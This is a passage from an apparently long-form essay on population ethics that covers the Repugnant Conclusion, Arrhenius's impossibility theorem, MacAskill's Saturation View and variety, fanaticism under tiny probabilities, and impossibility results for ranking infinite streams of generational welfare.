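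If the alternatives are this bad, perhaps the Repugnant Conclusion is true. A group of 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, among them Broome, Fleurbaey, Greaves, Ng and Sebo, published a joint statement called *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues 2021) in the journal *Utilitas*. They agreed that an approach to population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the field's central aim. Their reasons differed, since some think the conclusion is true and others are unsure. The statement therefore shows that many specialists no longer treat the conclusion as a decisive objection to a theory, but not that they believe it.

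Another argument for preferring a huge population with barely good lives to a smaller one with excellent lives starts from chances of existing. Suppose each of a trillion possible people has a 1% chance of a life at welfare level 100 and will otherwise never exist. Nebel assumes that an extra chance of a life worth living is better for someone, which he calls the Probable Addition Principle. It would then be better for each person to、have a life at level 1 in the other 99% of cases than not to exist. If never existing is no worse than a barely good life, this first step fails. The improved gamble has an expected welfare of 1.99, so a certain life at level 3 is better still. If exactly 1% of the possible people would win the original gamble, it would produce 10 billion people at level 100. The certain option would produce a trillion people at level 3, and it is better for every possible person.

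Many people will reject Nebel's assumption because they doubt that existence can benefit anyone. Francis (2023) replaces this assumption in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, and also shows that Pareto principles and very modest assumptions about prudence are enough to reach a version of the conclusion. Nebel's argument still depends on following what is better for each person before the outcome is known. Fleurbaey rejects doing so when outcomes are unequal. In the first option, the lucky 1% live at 100 and everyone else never exists. Whether that is inequality again depends on whether non-existence can be worse for someone.

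The Very Repugnant Conclusion seems harder to accept, and Arrhenius suggests that one might reject only this conclusion by giving suffering extra weight. But no finite weight is enough. If the suffering of the billion people at −100 counts ten times as much, it takes just over 1.8 trillion people at 1 to outweigh P, instead of just over 900 billion. Much of what makes the conclusion worse is the tyranny of aggregation, which also arises among people who exist either way. Imagine a population of 1,001 billion people at 2, which the total view already ranks above P. If a billion of them fall to −100 and the rest rise to 3, the total increases from 2,002 billion to 2,900 billion.

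Resistance to these conclusions comes largely from intuition, and psychologists have studied how widely people share philosophers' intuitions. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments in which 5,776 participants from outside the field judged hypothetical human populations that differed in size and in how good the lives were. On average, participants gave more weight to suffering than to happiness. They considered it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. Most person-affecting views accept only the second of these judgments.

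Participants in studies by Caviola and colleagues cared about both the total and the average welfare of a population. They even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world when this raised the average, a result that philosophers usually treat as a decisive objection to the average view. When prompted to reflect, they leaned more towards the larger total. The results are poor evidence for any one theory, since no standard theory fits all of them, and answers might change if people had to choose among several populations at once. But the results weaken arguments that start from what everyone supposedly finds obvious.

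### Leaving some futures unranked

Broome's argument about Ann suggests that adding a person often makes a future neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. One way to allow this is to use a range of critical levels instead of one, and to call a future better only if it has the higher total at every level in the range. With a range from 0 to 10, P and Q are unranked, because Q has the higher total at a critical level of 0 and P has a much higher total at 10. P and a future with a trillion people at 1 are also unranked, so the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow.

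With a neutral range, adding lives that are supposed to make no difference in value can, surprisingly, stop a clear loss from making the future worse. Suppose everyone in P loses 0.1, which alone would make the future worse, and a billion people at 5 also come into existence. The total rises by 4 billion at a critical level of 0 and falls by 6 billion at a critical level of 10, so the futures with and without these changes are unranked. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy.

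Parfit later proposed that comparisons between populations of different sizes are imprecise. Each round of the Mere Addition Paradox then shows only that the new population isn't worse than the old one. This relation needn't be transitive, so P might still be better than T. But we can also go from P to T in one round, by adding 990 billion people at 1 and then raising the average from 1.79 to 3 while making everyone equally well off. If the addition doesn't make P worse, and T is better than the population after the addition, then P can't be better than T. Someone who accepts imprecision can avoid saying that T is better than P, but can't hold that T is worse without rejecting one of the two steps.

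Gaps in the ranking don't avoid Arrhenius's theorem either, because the theorem doesn't assume that every pair of populations is comparable. The range from 0 to 10 violates both Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition, because it leaves unranked some pairs that these conditions require us to rank. Defenders of the range can at least say that it never favours the addition that seems worse.

### Goods that outrank any amount of others

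The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul waiting in heaven who can have either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will be successful, cheerful and popular, and will die at 77. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like that of someone floating very drunk in a warm bath, but will live as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life better by the same small amount, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

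In *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, Carlson (2015) uses this idea to avoid Arrhenius's theorem. He measures each life with two numbers, (h, l), where h is the amount of higher goods and l the amount of lower ones. Lives with more h are better, and l matters only when h is equal. We can then add up each number separately across the population and rank futures in the same way. If everyone in P has (1, 0), the total is (10 billion, 0). A population of any size in which everyone has (0, 3) has no higher goods, so it is worse than P.

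This view meets all five of Arrhenius's conditions. Weak Quality Addition holds because adding excellent lives raises the total of higher goods, while adding terrible lives lowers it, however many barely good lives are added with them. General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism hold because a slight loss never includes any higher good. The theorem's proof assumes that a finite number of slight losses can turn an excellent life into a terrible one, which is false on Carlson's view. The steps of Thomas's simpler proof also cannot lead from Haydn's level down to the oyster's.

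It is unclear which goods could work this way, since love, knowledge and autonomy all seem to come in degrees, so a life could lose them gradually. Carlson suggests that an excellent life might instead need a combination of different goods, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and freedom. A life with only one of them could keep improving without ever becoming excellent, and adding a new kind of good would be more than a slight change. Nebel has suggested that whether a life is meaningful at all may matter more than how meaningful it is. These proposals are coherent, but each makes a great deal depend on a boundary that is likely to be vague.

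The view also has harsh consequences for people who lack the higher goods. On this view, adding one more life like Haydn's is better than giving any number of people longer or more pleasant lives without higher goods. The philosopher Baker, who once found such views attractive, has since argued against them on the grounds that good and bad lives seem able to outweigh each other.

Thornley argues that the impossibility returns once risk is involved. Suppose a policy raises by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ the chance that one person will lose their autonomy and have a life of mere pleasure. If you had tossed a coin with that chance of heads a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one heads would be below 10⁻⁷³. It seems that improving enough other lives could make up for such a small risk, even if those lives contain only lower goods. But if one increase of this size is acceptable,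 so is another. After 10¹⁰⁰ of them the person is certain to lose their autonomy, and by transitivity the whole series is acceptable. The series crosses the gap between higher and lower goods that protected Carlson's view, so Arrhenius's conditions and his theorem apply again.

Carlson's view avoids this only if a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of losing a higher good outweighs any amount of lower goods, which is very hard to believe as advice for a government. One could still use the view to rank fully specified futures, which contain no risk, and look for a different theory of gambles, but that would mean giving up Harsanyi's framework. If an excellent life is better than a pleasant one by more than any number of small improvements, then a gamble with any chance of the excellent life, however small, is better than the certainty of the pleasant one, and this violates continuity.

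### Whether creating lives can make a future better

On all the views so far, apart from the person-affecting ones, extra lives can make a future better if those lives are good enough. Knutsson (2024) thinks this is the mistake behind most of the puzzles. In his view, adding beings never makes things better in itself, there is no such thing as positive welfare, and the best possible population is an empty one. He denies that one person's happiness can make up for another's misery.

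The philosopher Christoph Fehige compared a person with no frustrated desires to a barrel full to the brim. Removing a glass of water makes the barrel less full, but nothing can make it fuller. Similarly, a life in which every desire came true would be neutral, and a single frustrated desire would make it slightly bad. Singer had objected to what a similar view implies about having happy children, but Knutsson accepts that creating people is generally wrong. The philosopher Clark Wolf proposed a less sweeping theory, which ranks futures first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. If nobody in P or Q is miserable, their ranking depends on those other principles.

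Knutsson avoids the conclusion of Arrhenius's theorem by rejecting one of its assumptions, General Non-Extreme Priority. He holds that no number of people moving from barely good lives to excellent ones would justify making a miserable person's life slightly worse. Many people share that reaction when the misery is extreme, and Knutsson is right that the theorem simply assumes otherwise. His view is less convincing when the suffering is mild. If 10 billion people have lives like Haydn's and one of them has a toothache for an afternoon, Knutsson's view implies that this future is worse than one in which nobody exists.

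Knutsson replies that people's intuitions about such cases differ, and that philosophers who find population ethics unsolved may be more likely to write about it. Participants in Caviola's experiments judged it good to create happy people, but Knutsson considers majority opinion "close to no argument". On his view there is a best future, and it is literally best for everyone, because nobody in it could do better in another future.

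## Whether the best future repeats one kind of life

Knutsson's best future is empty, but on most theories that let good lives improve a future, the best one would contain as many copies as possible of a single extremely good life. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the Monoculture Problem in *The Saturation View*, a draft that the research organisation Forethought published in April 2026. About two weeks later, he answered readers in a follow-up of the same name and said that he and the philosopher Christian Tarsney were working on an academic paper about the saturation view.

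### From varied lives to identical copies

Suppose three people lead very different but excellent lives, with a welfare of 90, 95 and 100. MacAskill's argument then runs as follows:

1. Raise the first two people to 100 and leave their lives as different as before. Two people gain and nobody loses, so by the Pareto principle the new future is better.
2. Compare this with a future that contains three identical copies of the best life, each at 100. The welfare levels are the same, so by anonymity the two futures are equally good.
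3. By transitivity, the three copies are better than the three varied lives we started with.

The same steps work for any number of people. They don't require adding up people's welfare, so prioritarians and supporters of leximin reach the same conclusion as utilitarians.

So far nobody has had to make this choice, and governments that enforced uniformity have tended to make people worse off. Digital minds would change that, because people could search for the design that produces the most welfare from given resources and copy it exactly. Unless returns diminished, a maximiser would give that design all the resources, however small its advantage. Copies may also use fewer resources. A reader of *Population ethics and the value of variety*, an earlier online essay, guessed that running a second copy of a mind might take a ten-thousandth of the resources needed to run a new one, since the two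 could share stored data.

The copies might not be so well off. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter objected that they would either falsely believe they had met other kinds of people or live in a very dull world. If a good life includes friendship with someone different, a maximiser would have to copy whole communities. That is a milder kind of monoculture, and many people may not mind a million copies of an improved Earth.

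### Whether variety matters in itself

MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight more wonderful than any felt so far. He considers it a tremendous loss if that moment never happens because the future instead repeats, almost endlessly, another moment that is very slightly better. He also compares lives with works of art and achievements. Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any replica of it, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth.

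MacAskill's other main argument starts with a single life. Offered an extremely long life, most of us wouldn't spend it repeating our best moment, even if we could never get bored. He extends this to whole futures by asking which we would choose if we had to live every life in them, one after another. But many people want to keep the same spouse or religion, and a reader of *Population ethics and the value of variety* pointed out that the same test would then favour a future in which everyone shares one religion. The essay distinguishes between kinds of goods. Someone with amnesia can happily eat the same ice cream twice, for example, but a composer would be horrified to have written the same song twice.

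There are two ways to explain the preference for variety without giving variety any value of its own. The first is that variety is useful. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill to argue that people discover which lives are worth living by trying different ones. This is a good reason to want variety now. But when we compare complete futures, each future's welfare already includes what its inhabitants gain from their discoveries, so usefulness can't make the varied future better if its welfare is still lower. We may still prefer that future because we can't help thinking of variety as useful. A reader of *The Saturation View* on the forum LessWrong suspected that this was the source of MacAskill's sense of loss. With no memory of past experiences, that reader would choose the better experience again.

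The other explanation is that variety hedges against mistakes about what is valuable. Suppose only one of two kinds of life has any value, and we think each is equally likely to be the valuable one. Creating 100 lives of one kind gives us an even chance of 100 good lives or none, while creating 50 of each guarantees 50 good lives. The expected number is 50 either way, so hedging is a reason for variety only if we are averse to that sort of risk. MacAskill accepts that both explanations account for part of the intuition, but a monoculture still seems worse to him after he has allowed for them.

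### How the Saturation View works

On the Saturation View, near-copies of an experience add less and less value as their number grows. We can picture types of experience, such as awe or contentment, as points on a map, with similar types close together. An experience's type does not include how much welfare it has. Each good experience adds intensity, in proportion to its welfare, to its own point and those nearby. The value of each region rises with its intensity, but more and more slowly, and can never exceed a fixed ceiling. In the standard version, bad experiences are counted separately in the same way, and the value of a future is the total for good experiences minus the total for bad ones.

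Forethought's draft illustrates this with a grid of nine cells. The eight outer cells are types of experience with substantial welfare, and the centre is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, with a welfare between −0.01 and 0.01. An experience of an outer type divides its welfare equally among its own cell and every cell that touches it, even at a corner. A barely good experience adds only to the centre. A cell with intensity x has a value of

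x ÷ (x + 1),

which is 0.5 when x is 1, 0.75 when x is 3, and always below 1.

A cell in the middle of a side touches five others, so a monoculture of that type can add value in six cells, and the future's value stays below 6 however many copies there are. A monoculture of a corner type can add value in only four cells. A future with all eight outer types can add value in every cell, and its value can approach 9. The table compares a monoculture of a side type with a future that divides the same total welfare equally among the eight types.

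| Total welfare | Value of the monoculture | Value of the varied future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 20 | 4.62 | 6.04 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| 60,000 | 5.999 | 8.998 |

A varied future with a total welfare of 20 is already better than any monoculture, even one with a trillion times as much welfare.

MacAskill intends the real map to be far larger, with the equivalent of at least trillions of trillions of cells, and each experience to affect only a tiny part of it. He also wants value to rise almost linearly with the number of near-copies until that number is enormous, so a second copy of a blissful life is worth nearly as much as the first. His view differs from the idea that two identical experiences count as only one. On that idea, an exact copy adds nothing, but a copy in which one background object is a different colour counts in full, so the best future could contain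 a vast number of almost identical lives.

### Which step of the Mere Addition Paradox fails

In the Mere Addition Paradox, we reach a huge population of barely good lives by adding people and then levelling everyone's welfare. On the Saturation View, the levelling can make the future worse. Suppose each of the eight outer types has a total welfare of 10^50. Adding 10^100 barely good experiences at 0.001 each makes this future slightly better. But if we then replace everything with barely good experiences, only the centre has any value and the future's total value falls below 1, even if average welfare rises and everyone becomes equally well off.

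MacAskill therefore rejects Non-Antiegalitarianism, the principle behind the levelling step, in cases where levelling reduces variety. He keeps a version that applies when everyone's type stays the same, and he restricts the addition step, the Pareto principle and anonymity in the same way. The view also violates General Non-Extreme Priority, one of the conditions in Arrhenius's theorem, because once a future is near its maximum value, no fixed number of large benefits is guaranteed to make up for a slight loss to someone badly off.

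The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because some excellent futures, though not all, are better than any number of barely good experiences. In the toy model, one unit of welfare of a side type has a value of 0.86, while 10,000 barely good experiences with welfare of 0.001 each have a combined value of 0.91. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) found that two leading variable-value views are similarly limited, since they come close to the total view under plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time. MacAskill wants his own view to approximate the total view for ordinary populations, so it may have many of the same implications there.

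The escape also works only if barely good experiences cover a small part of the map. MacAskill argues that some types of experience, such as creative insight, don't exist in barely good forms. That is plausible for single experiences but not for whole lives, since a life can combine great joys with great suffering and still be barely worth living. He leans towards counting experiences rather than lives, and accepts that a vast population of such "rollercoaster" lives could then be better than a smaller one of excellent lives, a conclusion he doesn't find repugnant. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *The Saturation View* argued that the Very Repugnant Conclusion returns too, because there may be endlessly many complex experiences in which good and bad almost cancel out. That depends on how much of the map those experiences could cover.

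### Tiny chances of enormous value

A bound on value also changes how we should compare gambles. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. In a related example, a donor can spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria or to fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. If we maximise expected total welfare, we should fund the research, even if the same money could save a billion people from malaria.

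Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. In their example, you have a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to replace it with a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then offers to multiply the years by ten again for another 0.1% cut in the probability, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 trades you have less than one chance in 10^21 of living any longer. They prove that every theory must accept such long shots, sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or give up transitivity. If we rank gambles by expected value, we can avoid the long shots only if value has an upper limit.

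The Saturation View has that limit. If no future can be worth more than M, a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and nothing otherwise is worth at most p × M. A guaranteed future worth v is therefore better than any such gamble with p below v ÷ M. In the toy model M is 9, so a guaranteed future worth 4.5 is better than any such gamble with less than an even chance of success.

This view requires extreme caution when things are already good. A certain future worth 8.85 is better than a 98% chance of a future with a trillion times as much welfare, because 98% of 9 is only 8.82. MacAskill thinks the view at least explains why we should stop trading with the devil. Once a future contains nearly every kind of good experience in abundance, multiplying its welfare by ten mostly adds near-copies, which aren't worth the risk.

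Wilkinson would rather accept fanaticism, arguing that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a chance of 1 in a million. Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism makes our choices depend on remote events we can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

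### Infinite worlds

The total view has trouble with infinite populations. It implies that ending a famine would not make an infinite world better, because adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it the same. On the Saturation View, every future has a finite value, even if infinitely many people live in it. In the toy model, an infinite monoculture of a side type is worth 6, and adding even one good experience of a type that reaches an empty cell raises that value.

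But adding more lives of the same type to that monoculture makes no difference. If the universe already contains every kind of experience infinitely many times, nothing anyone does can improve it. Several readers raised this problem, and MacAskill accepts that we may live in such a universe. He prefers to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive fraction. An extra good life then adds an infinitely small amount of value, which restores a reason to help people, but only as a tie-breaker between otherwise equal futures. If we weren't sure the universe was infinite in this way, we would in effect plan for the possibility that it wasn't.

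### Better for nobody

Elliott Thornley, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, objected that moving from the monoculture to the varied future makes someone's life worse and nobody's better. In the example with three lives, two people fall from 100 to 95 and 90, and they get nothing from the added variety.

*The Reified Referent* develops the objection with a case in which nobody's welfare changes. Two people live in sealed rooms and will never hear of each other. In one world, both eat a wonderful meal. In a second world, one person eats the meal and the other gets an equally good foot massage. On the Saturation View, the second world is better, though neither person would have any reason to prefer it. The essay also discusses whether adding up welfare has the same fault, since nobody experiences the total. It describes this as puzzling, and tentatively answers that the total changes only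 when someone's welfare does.

MacAskill replies that variety is a feature of the whole world and needn't benefit anyone. The strict Pareto principle also rules out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond what they do for someone's welfare. This is a fair reply to anyone who believes in such values, but Thornley can reject them all. MacAskill adds that choosing a varied life over endless repetition of its best moment does no wrong to the moments that could have been better. Morally, he suggests, we might think of everyone as living one life. But a person who leads a varied life benefits from its variety, and no one lives all the lives in a varied future to benefit in the same way. Critics who accept the separateness of persons will think the analogy repeats utilitarianism's original mistake of treating different people as if they were one.

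### Lives elsewhere and cheap suffering

The Saturation View violates separability. In the toy model, an experience of a side type with a welfare of 6 adds 3 to an empty world, but only about 0.0006 to a world that already contains 600 units of that type. The experience is equally good for the person who has it in both worlds. Tarsney himself, with Geruso and Spears in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, has used this kind of objection against a theory that adds up the average welfare of each generation. They complain that the value of a new life on that theory still depends on lives that seem irrelevant.

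MacAskill answers that variety is a relation between lives, so anyone who values it must give up separability. On his full theory, the ancient Egyptians affect the value of a new life only if their experiences were very similar to those in it and there were an enormous number of them. If trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks we would have good reason to create something new instead. A reader with an identical twin asked whether he now had less moral worth. Because value rises almost in a straight line as the first similar lives are added, one twin would make practically no difference. But the objection still applies to very large populations, which are the cases the view was meant to handle better than its rivals.

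The problem is more serious when the experiences are bad. If a toy world contains only 600 units of one type of suffering, 6 more units lower its value by about 0.0006, and one barely good experience at 0.001 raises it by about 0.001, so adding both makes the world better. The new victims suffer as much as the first ones did, but their suffering lowers the world's value by less. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has a limit, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

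MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. One alternative is to limit only positive value and let suffering add up in full. But this brings back fanaticism, because a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. Another is to set the limit for suffering much further from zero than the limit for good experiences. Some amount of varied suffering would then be too bad for any good lives to outweigh, but additional suffering would still eventually make the future barely worse.

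He also argues that any theory with a limit on how bad a universe can be has a similar problem if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. You can arrange for one barely good life to exist if the universe is empty, and for a trillion people to suffer if it is full. If the full universe is bad enough already, the trillion victims lower its value by almost nothing, so the theory favours the arrangement. The result is no easier to accept just because other theories have the same problem.

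A LessWrong reader of *The Saturation View* thought the view might also make suffering on factory farms count for less, because animals' experiences may be less varied than people's. MacAskill could avoid this by setting the number of near-copies needed for saturation far above the number of farm animals.

### Inequality

Another reader worried that the view favours inequality. If a billion people already live similar, moderately good lives, it might be better to use extra resources to make one person a tycoon than to share the resources out. MacAskill replies that making someone better off doesn't in itself add variety, since welfare isn't part of an experience's type. The tycoon's life would add variety only if it were different in kind. When variety is the same, inequality never makes a future better, and a prioritarian version of the view would say it makes the future worse. But he accepts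 that an unequal future can be better because it is more varied, just as someone who values art might prefer an unequal world with great art to an equal one without any.

This is one reason he prefers to count experiences. If whole lives were the unit, the view would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people would gain more. But counting experiences also has an awkward consequence. If one life contained all eight outer types of experience in equal amounts, endless copies of it would have a value approaching 9, so the toy model would no longer favour variety between lives. On the full map, no single life could cover more than a tiny part, but how large a part depends on how finely we divide experiences into types.

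### A map drawn to fit

MacAskill says that he chose the structure of the map to give plausible verdicts, and that it needn't correspond to any independent measure of similarity. He restricts barely good experiences to a small region partly because he finds the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant. Many philosophers adjust their theories to fit their judgements about cases, so this isn't a fault in itself. But it means that avoiding the conclusion gives the view little independent support.

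A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why value should have a limit at all, when a logarithm would also make each further copy count for less. If each cell in the toy model were worth log(1 + x), variety would still be valuable, but enough barely good experiences could make the centre worth more than any excellent future, and fanaticism would return. So a preference for variety supports diminishing returns, but not necessarily a limit. MacAskill's case for the limit is that some varied future of excellent lives seems better than any number of copies of one life. Someone who thinks that enough copies would be better can value variety and still expect the best future to be a monoculture, if each copy takes few enough resources.

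## Futures without end

Unlike the Saturation View, most other methods add up numbers with no upper limit, and they fail when there are infinitely many lives. Our universe may contain infinitely many. According to *Population ethics in an infinite universe* (Pivato, 2023), widely accepted theories in cosmology imply that spacetime is probably infinite, and if it is, its population probably is too.

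Suppose generations follow one another forever. Total welfare is infinite whether each generation has a welfare of 1 or each has 2, so the total view can't rank the second future higher, although every generation in it is better off. If some lives are bad, there may be no total at all. Suppose infinitely many people have a welfare of 1 and infinitely many have −1. If we count one good life, then one bad life, and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. If we count two good lives for every bad one, we never run out of either, and the running total grows without limit.

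### The Pareto principle against anonymity

Giving up totals doesn't solve the problem, because two of the basic conditions on a ranking now conflict. Suppose there is one person for every whole number, positive, negative or zero.

| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future K | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Future L | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

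L is better than K for person 0 and worse for nobody, so it is better by the Pareto principle. But L is also a rearrangement of K, in which each person gets the welfare that the next person up has in K, so the two are equally good by anonymity. This conflict can't arise in a finite population, where improving one life changes how many people are at each level. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) explains that a rearrangement can fit an infinite group into only part of itself.

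That paper studies a weaker kind of impartiality, permutation invariance. If we rearrange two futures in the same way, the ranking between them must stay the same. L can then be better than K, but other comparisons become impossible. Suppose that people live one after another with these levels of welfare:

- Future M: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …
- Future N: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …

The people who do better in M and the people who do better in N are both infinite groups, so we can pair them off and swap the two people in each pair. This turns M into N and N into M. If M were better than N, N would also have to be better than M, so neither is better. They can't be equally good either, because raising one more person in M from 0 to 1 would then make it better than N, and the same swapping argument rules that out. M and N are therefore incomparable, even though M has two good lives for every one in N.

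### Rankings that nobody can describe

Economists usually number the generations 1, 2, 3 and so on, and require only finite anonymity, meaning that rearranging the welfare of finitely many generations leaves a future equally good. This is compatible with the form of the Pareto principle used so far, which economists call strong Pareto. Together, the two conditions rank one future above another if, after finitely many swaps, it is at least as good for every generation and better for at least one. They leave many pairs of futures unranked, and economists have spent sixty years asking whether a complete ranking could satisfy both conditions.

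The first answer was an impossibility theorem, which Diamond (1965) presented in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* and credited to Menahem Yaari. It states that when each generation's welfare lies between 0 and 1, no complete and transitive ranking of futures satisfies all three of finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity. Continuity here means that a tiny change in every generation's welfare can't drastically change a future's place in the ranking.

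In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and asked only for a numerical social welfare function. They proved that none satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, even if each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1. The reason is that there aren't enough numbers:

1. Match each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction. For any cut-off r, take the future in which the generations with fractions below r have a welfare of 1 and the rest have 0.
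2. Raise one more generation to 1. By strong Pareto, the improved future gets a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers.
3. A higher cut-off gives infinitely many more generations a welfare of 1. After at most one swap, that future is better than the improved one from step 2, so the gaps for different cut-offs never overlap.
4. Every gap contains a fraction, so there can't be more gaps than fractions. But a cut-off can be any real number, and there are more real numbers than fractions.

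*Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) points out that the problem is assigning numbers rather than ranking. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying finite anonymity and strong Pareto exist. He started from the incomplete ranking and applied a general theorem that any such ranking can be extended to a complete one. That theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume they can pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. Svensson's proof therefore doesn't show how to rank the pairs that the incomplete ranking left unranked.

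*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) showed that this gap in our knowledge is permanent. Zame used finite anonymity and only weak Pareto, which requires a future to be better if every generation gains. For welfare levels from 0 to 1, nobody can prove that a ranking meeting both conditions exists from the axioms that suffice for almost all of formal economics. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it meets them. If welfare can only be 0 or 1, weak Pareto requires almost nothing, but Zame's results still hold with strong Pareto.

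Zame also thought that any such ranking would leave almost all pairs of futures tied. Greinecker and Nielsen proved this wrong in a correction with the same title, though his main results stand. Some of these rankings put one future above the other in almost every pair, but we can't find out which future ranks higher.

In *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, Lauwers (2009) reached a similar result for welfare levels of 0 and 1. He used finite anonymity and an intermediate Pareto condition, under which a future is better if infinitely many generations gain and none loses. Two futures illustrate his method. In future F, generations 1 to 9 have a welfare of 1, generations 10 to 99 have 0, generations 100 to 999 have 1, and so on. Future G swaps the 0s and 1s. F leads by 9 to 0 after 9 generations, G by 90 to 9 after 99, and F by 909 to 90 after 999, and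 the lead keeps changing forever.

A complete ranking still has to compare F with G. Suppose G is better, and start the alternation at generation 10 instead of generation 1, with everyone before that at 0 in both futures. The new F is then the same as the old G, and the new G is the old F without its first nine good generations, so the new F is better than the new G. Lauwers proved that, whichever infinite list of switching points we start with, we can change the verdict by deleting some of them. The ranking would therefore give us a non-Ramsey set. Lauwers recalls Hermann Weyl's remark that a proof that something exists, without a way to construct it, announces a treasure without saying where it is. Because no explicit construction of a non-Ramsey set is possible, nobody can construct the ranking explicitly either.

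### When a formula can exist

A numerical formula is possible if we weaken the Pareto principle enough. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) dealt with the case where the share of generations that gain approaches 100%, but left open the case where all but finitely many gain. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, October 2026) settled the open case. In each row of the table, a future must count as better if no generation loses and the stated generations gain.

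| Pareto condition | Who gains | When a numerical function with finite anonymity exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | At least one generation | Never |
| Intermediate | Infinitely many | Never |
| Density-one | A share approaching 100% | Only with finitely many welfare levels |
| Almost weak | All but finitely many | Only if no set of welfare levels is ordered like the integers |
| Weak | Every generation | Only if no set of welfare levels is ordered like the integers |

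A set ordered like the integers has no lowest or highest member. If the possible levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, they contain no such set, because any selection of them has a lowest member. The levels from 0 to 1 do contain one, namely …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, even though the scale has a top and a bottom. Dubey and Laguzzi show that when the possible levels contain such a set, every complete ranking with finite anonymity and almost weak Pareto is as impossible to describe as Svensson's.

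For levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, their function first favors the future with fewer generations at level 1. It breaks ties by the number at level 2, then level 3, and stops at the first level that infinitely many generations share. This satisfies full anonymity, so rearranging the generations never changes the score. But some huge gains don't affect the score either. If every tenth generation is at level 1, raising all the others from level 2 to level 1,000 leaves it unchanged.

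Later that month, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti found a function that works for all welfare levels from 0 to 1, in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* (2026). It satisfies full anonymity and never falls when welfare rises. It is also stationary, meaning that if two futures have the same first generation, removing that generation doesn't change which is better. Finally, it satisfies restricted dominance, meaning that if every generation is equally well off, lowering the first generation's welfare makes the future worse. In 2021 Geir Asheim, Kuntal Banerjee and Mitra had conjectured that no function could combine these properties, even with only finite anonymity.

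The function counts the generations below 1/2, breaks ties by the number below 1/3, then 2/3, and so on through a list of all the fractions. Raising everyone from just below 1/2 to exactly 1/2 cuts the first count from infinity to zero, and similar jumps occur at every other fraction. The order of the list also affects the result. A future with everyone at 0.55 beats one with a single generation at 0.4 and the rest at 0.9, but it would lose if the list began with 2/3. The function violates even weak Pareto. If welfare falls over the generations as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, doubling it for every generation leaves the score the same, because infinitely many generations are still below every fraction on the list.

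Full anonymity requires these major sacrifices, but there is a reason to want it. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber point out in *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity* that when two futures have different numbers of people in each generation, there is no natural way to match the people in one with the people in the other.

### Discounting later generations

Explicit formulas are easy to find if we give up finite anonymity too. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, describes how the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived one from five conditions, including continuity and stationarity. The only rankings that meet them all use a discounted sum,

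u₁ + αu₂ + α²u₃ + …,

where uₜ is the value of generation t's consumption and α is between 0 and 1. Because the weights shrink so quickly, the sum is finite whenever consumption stays within fixed limits.

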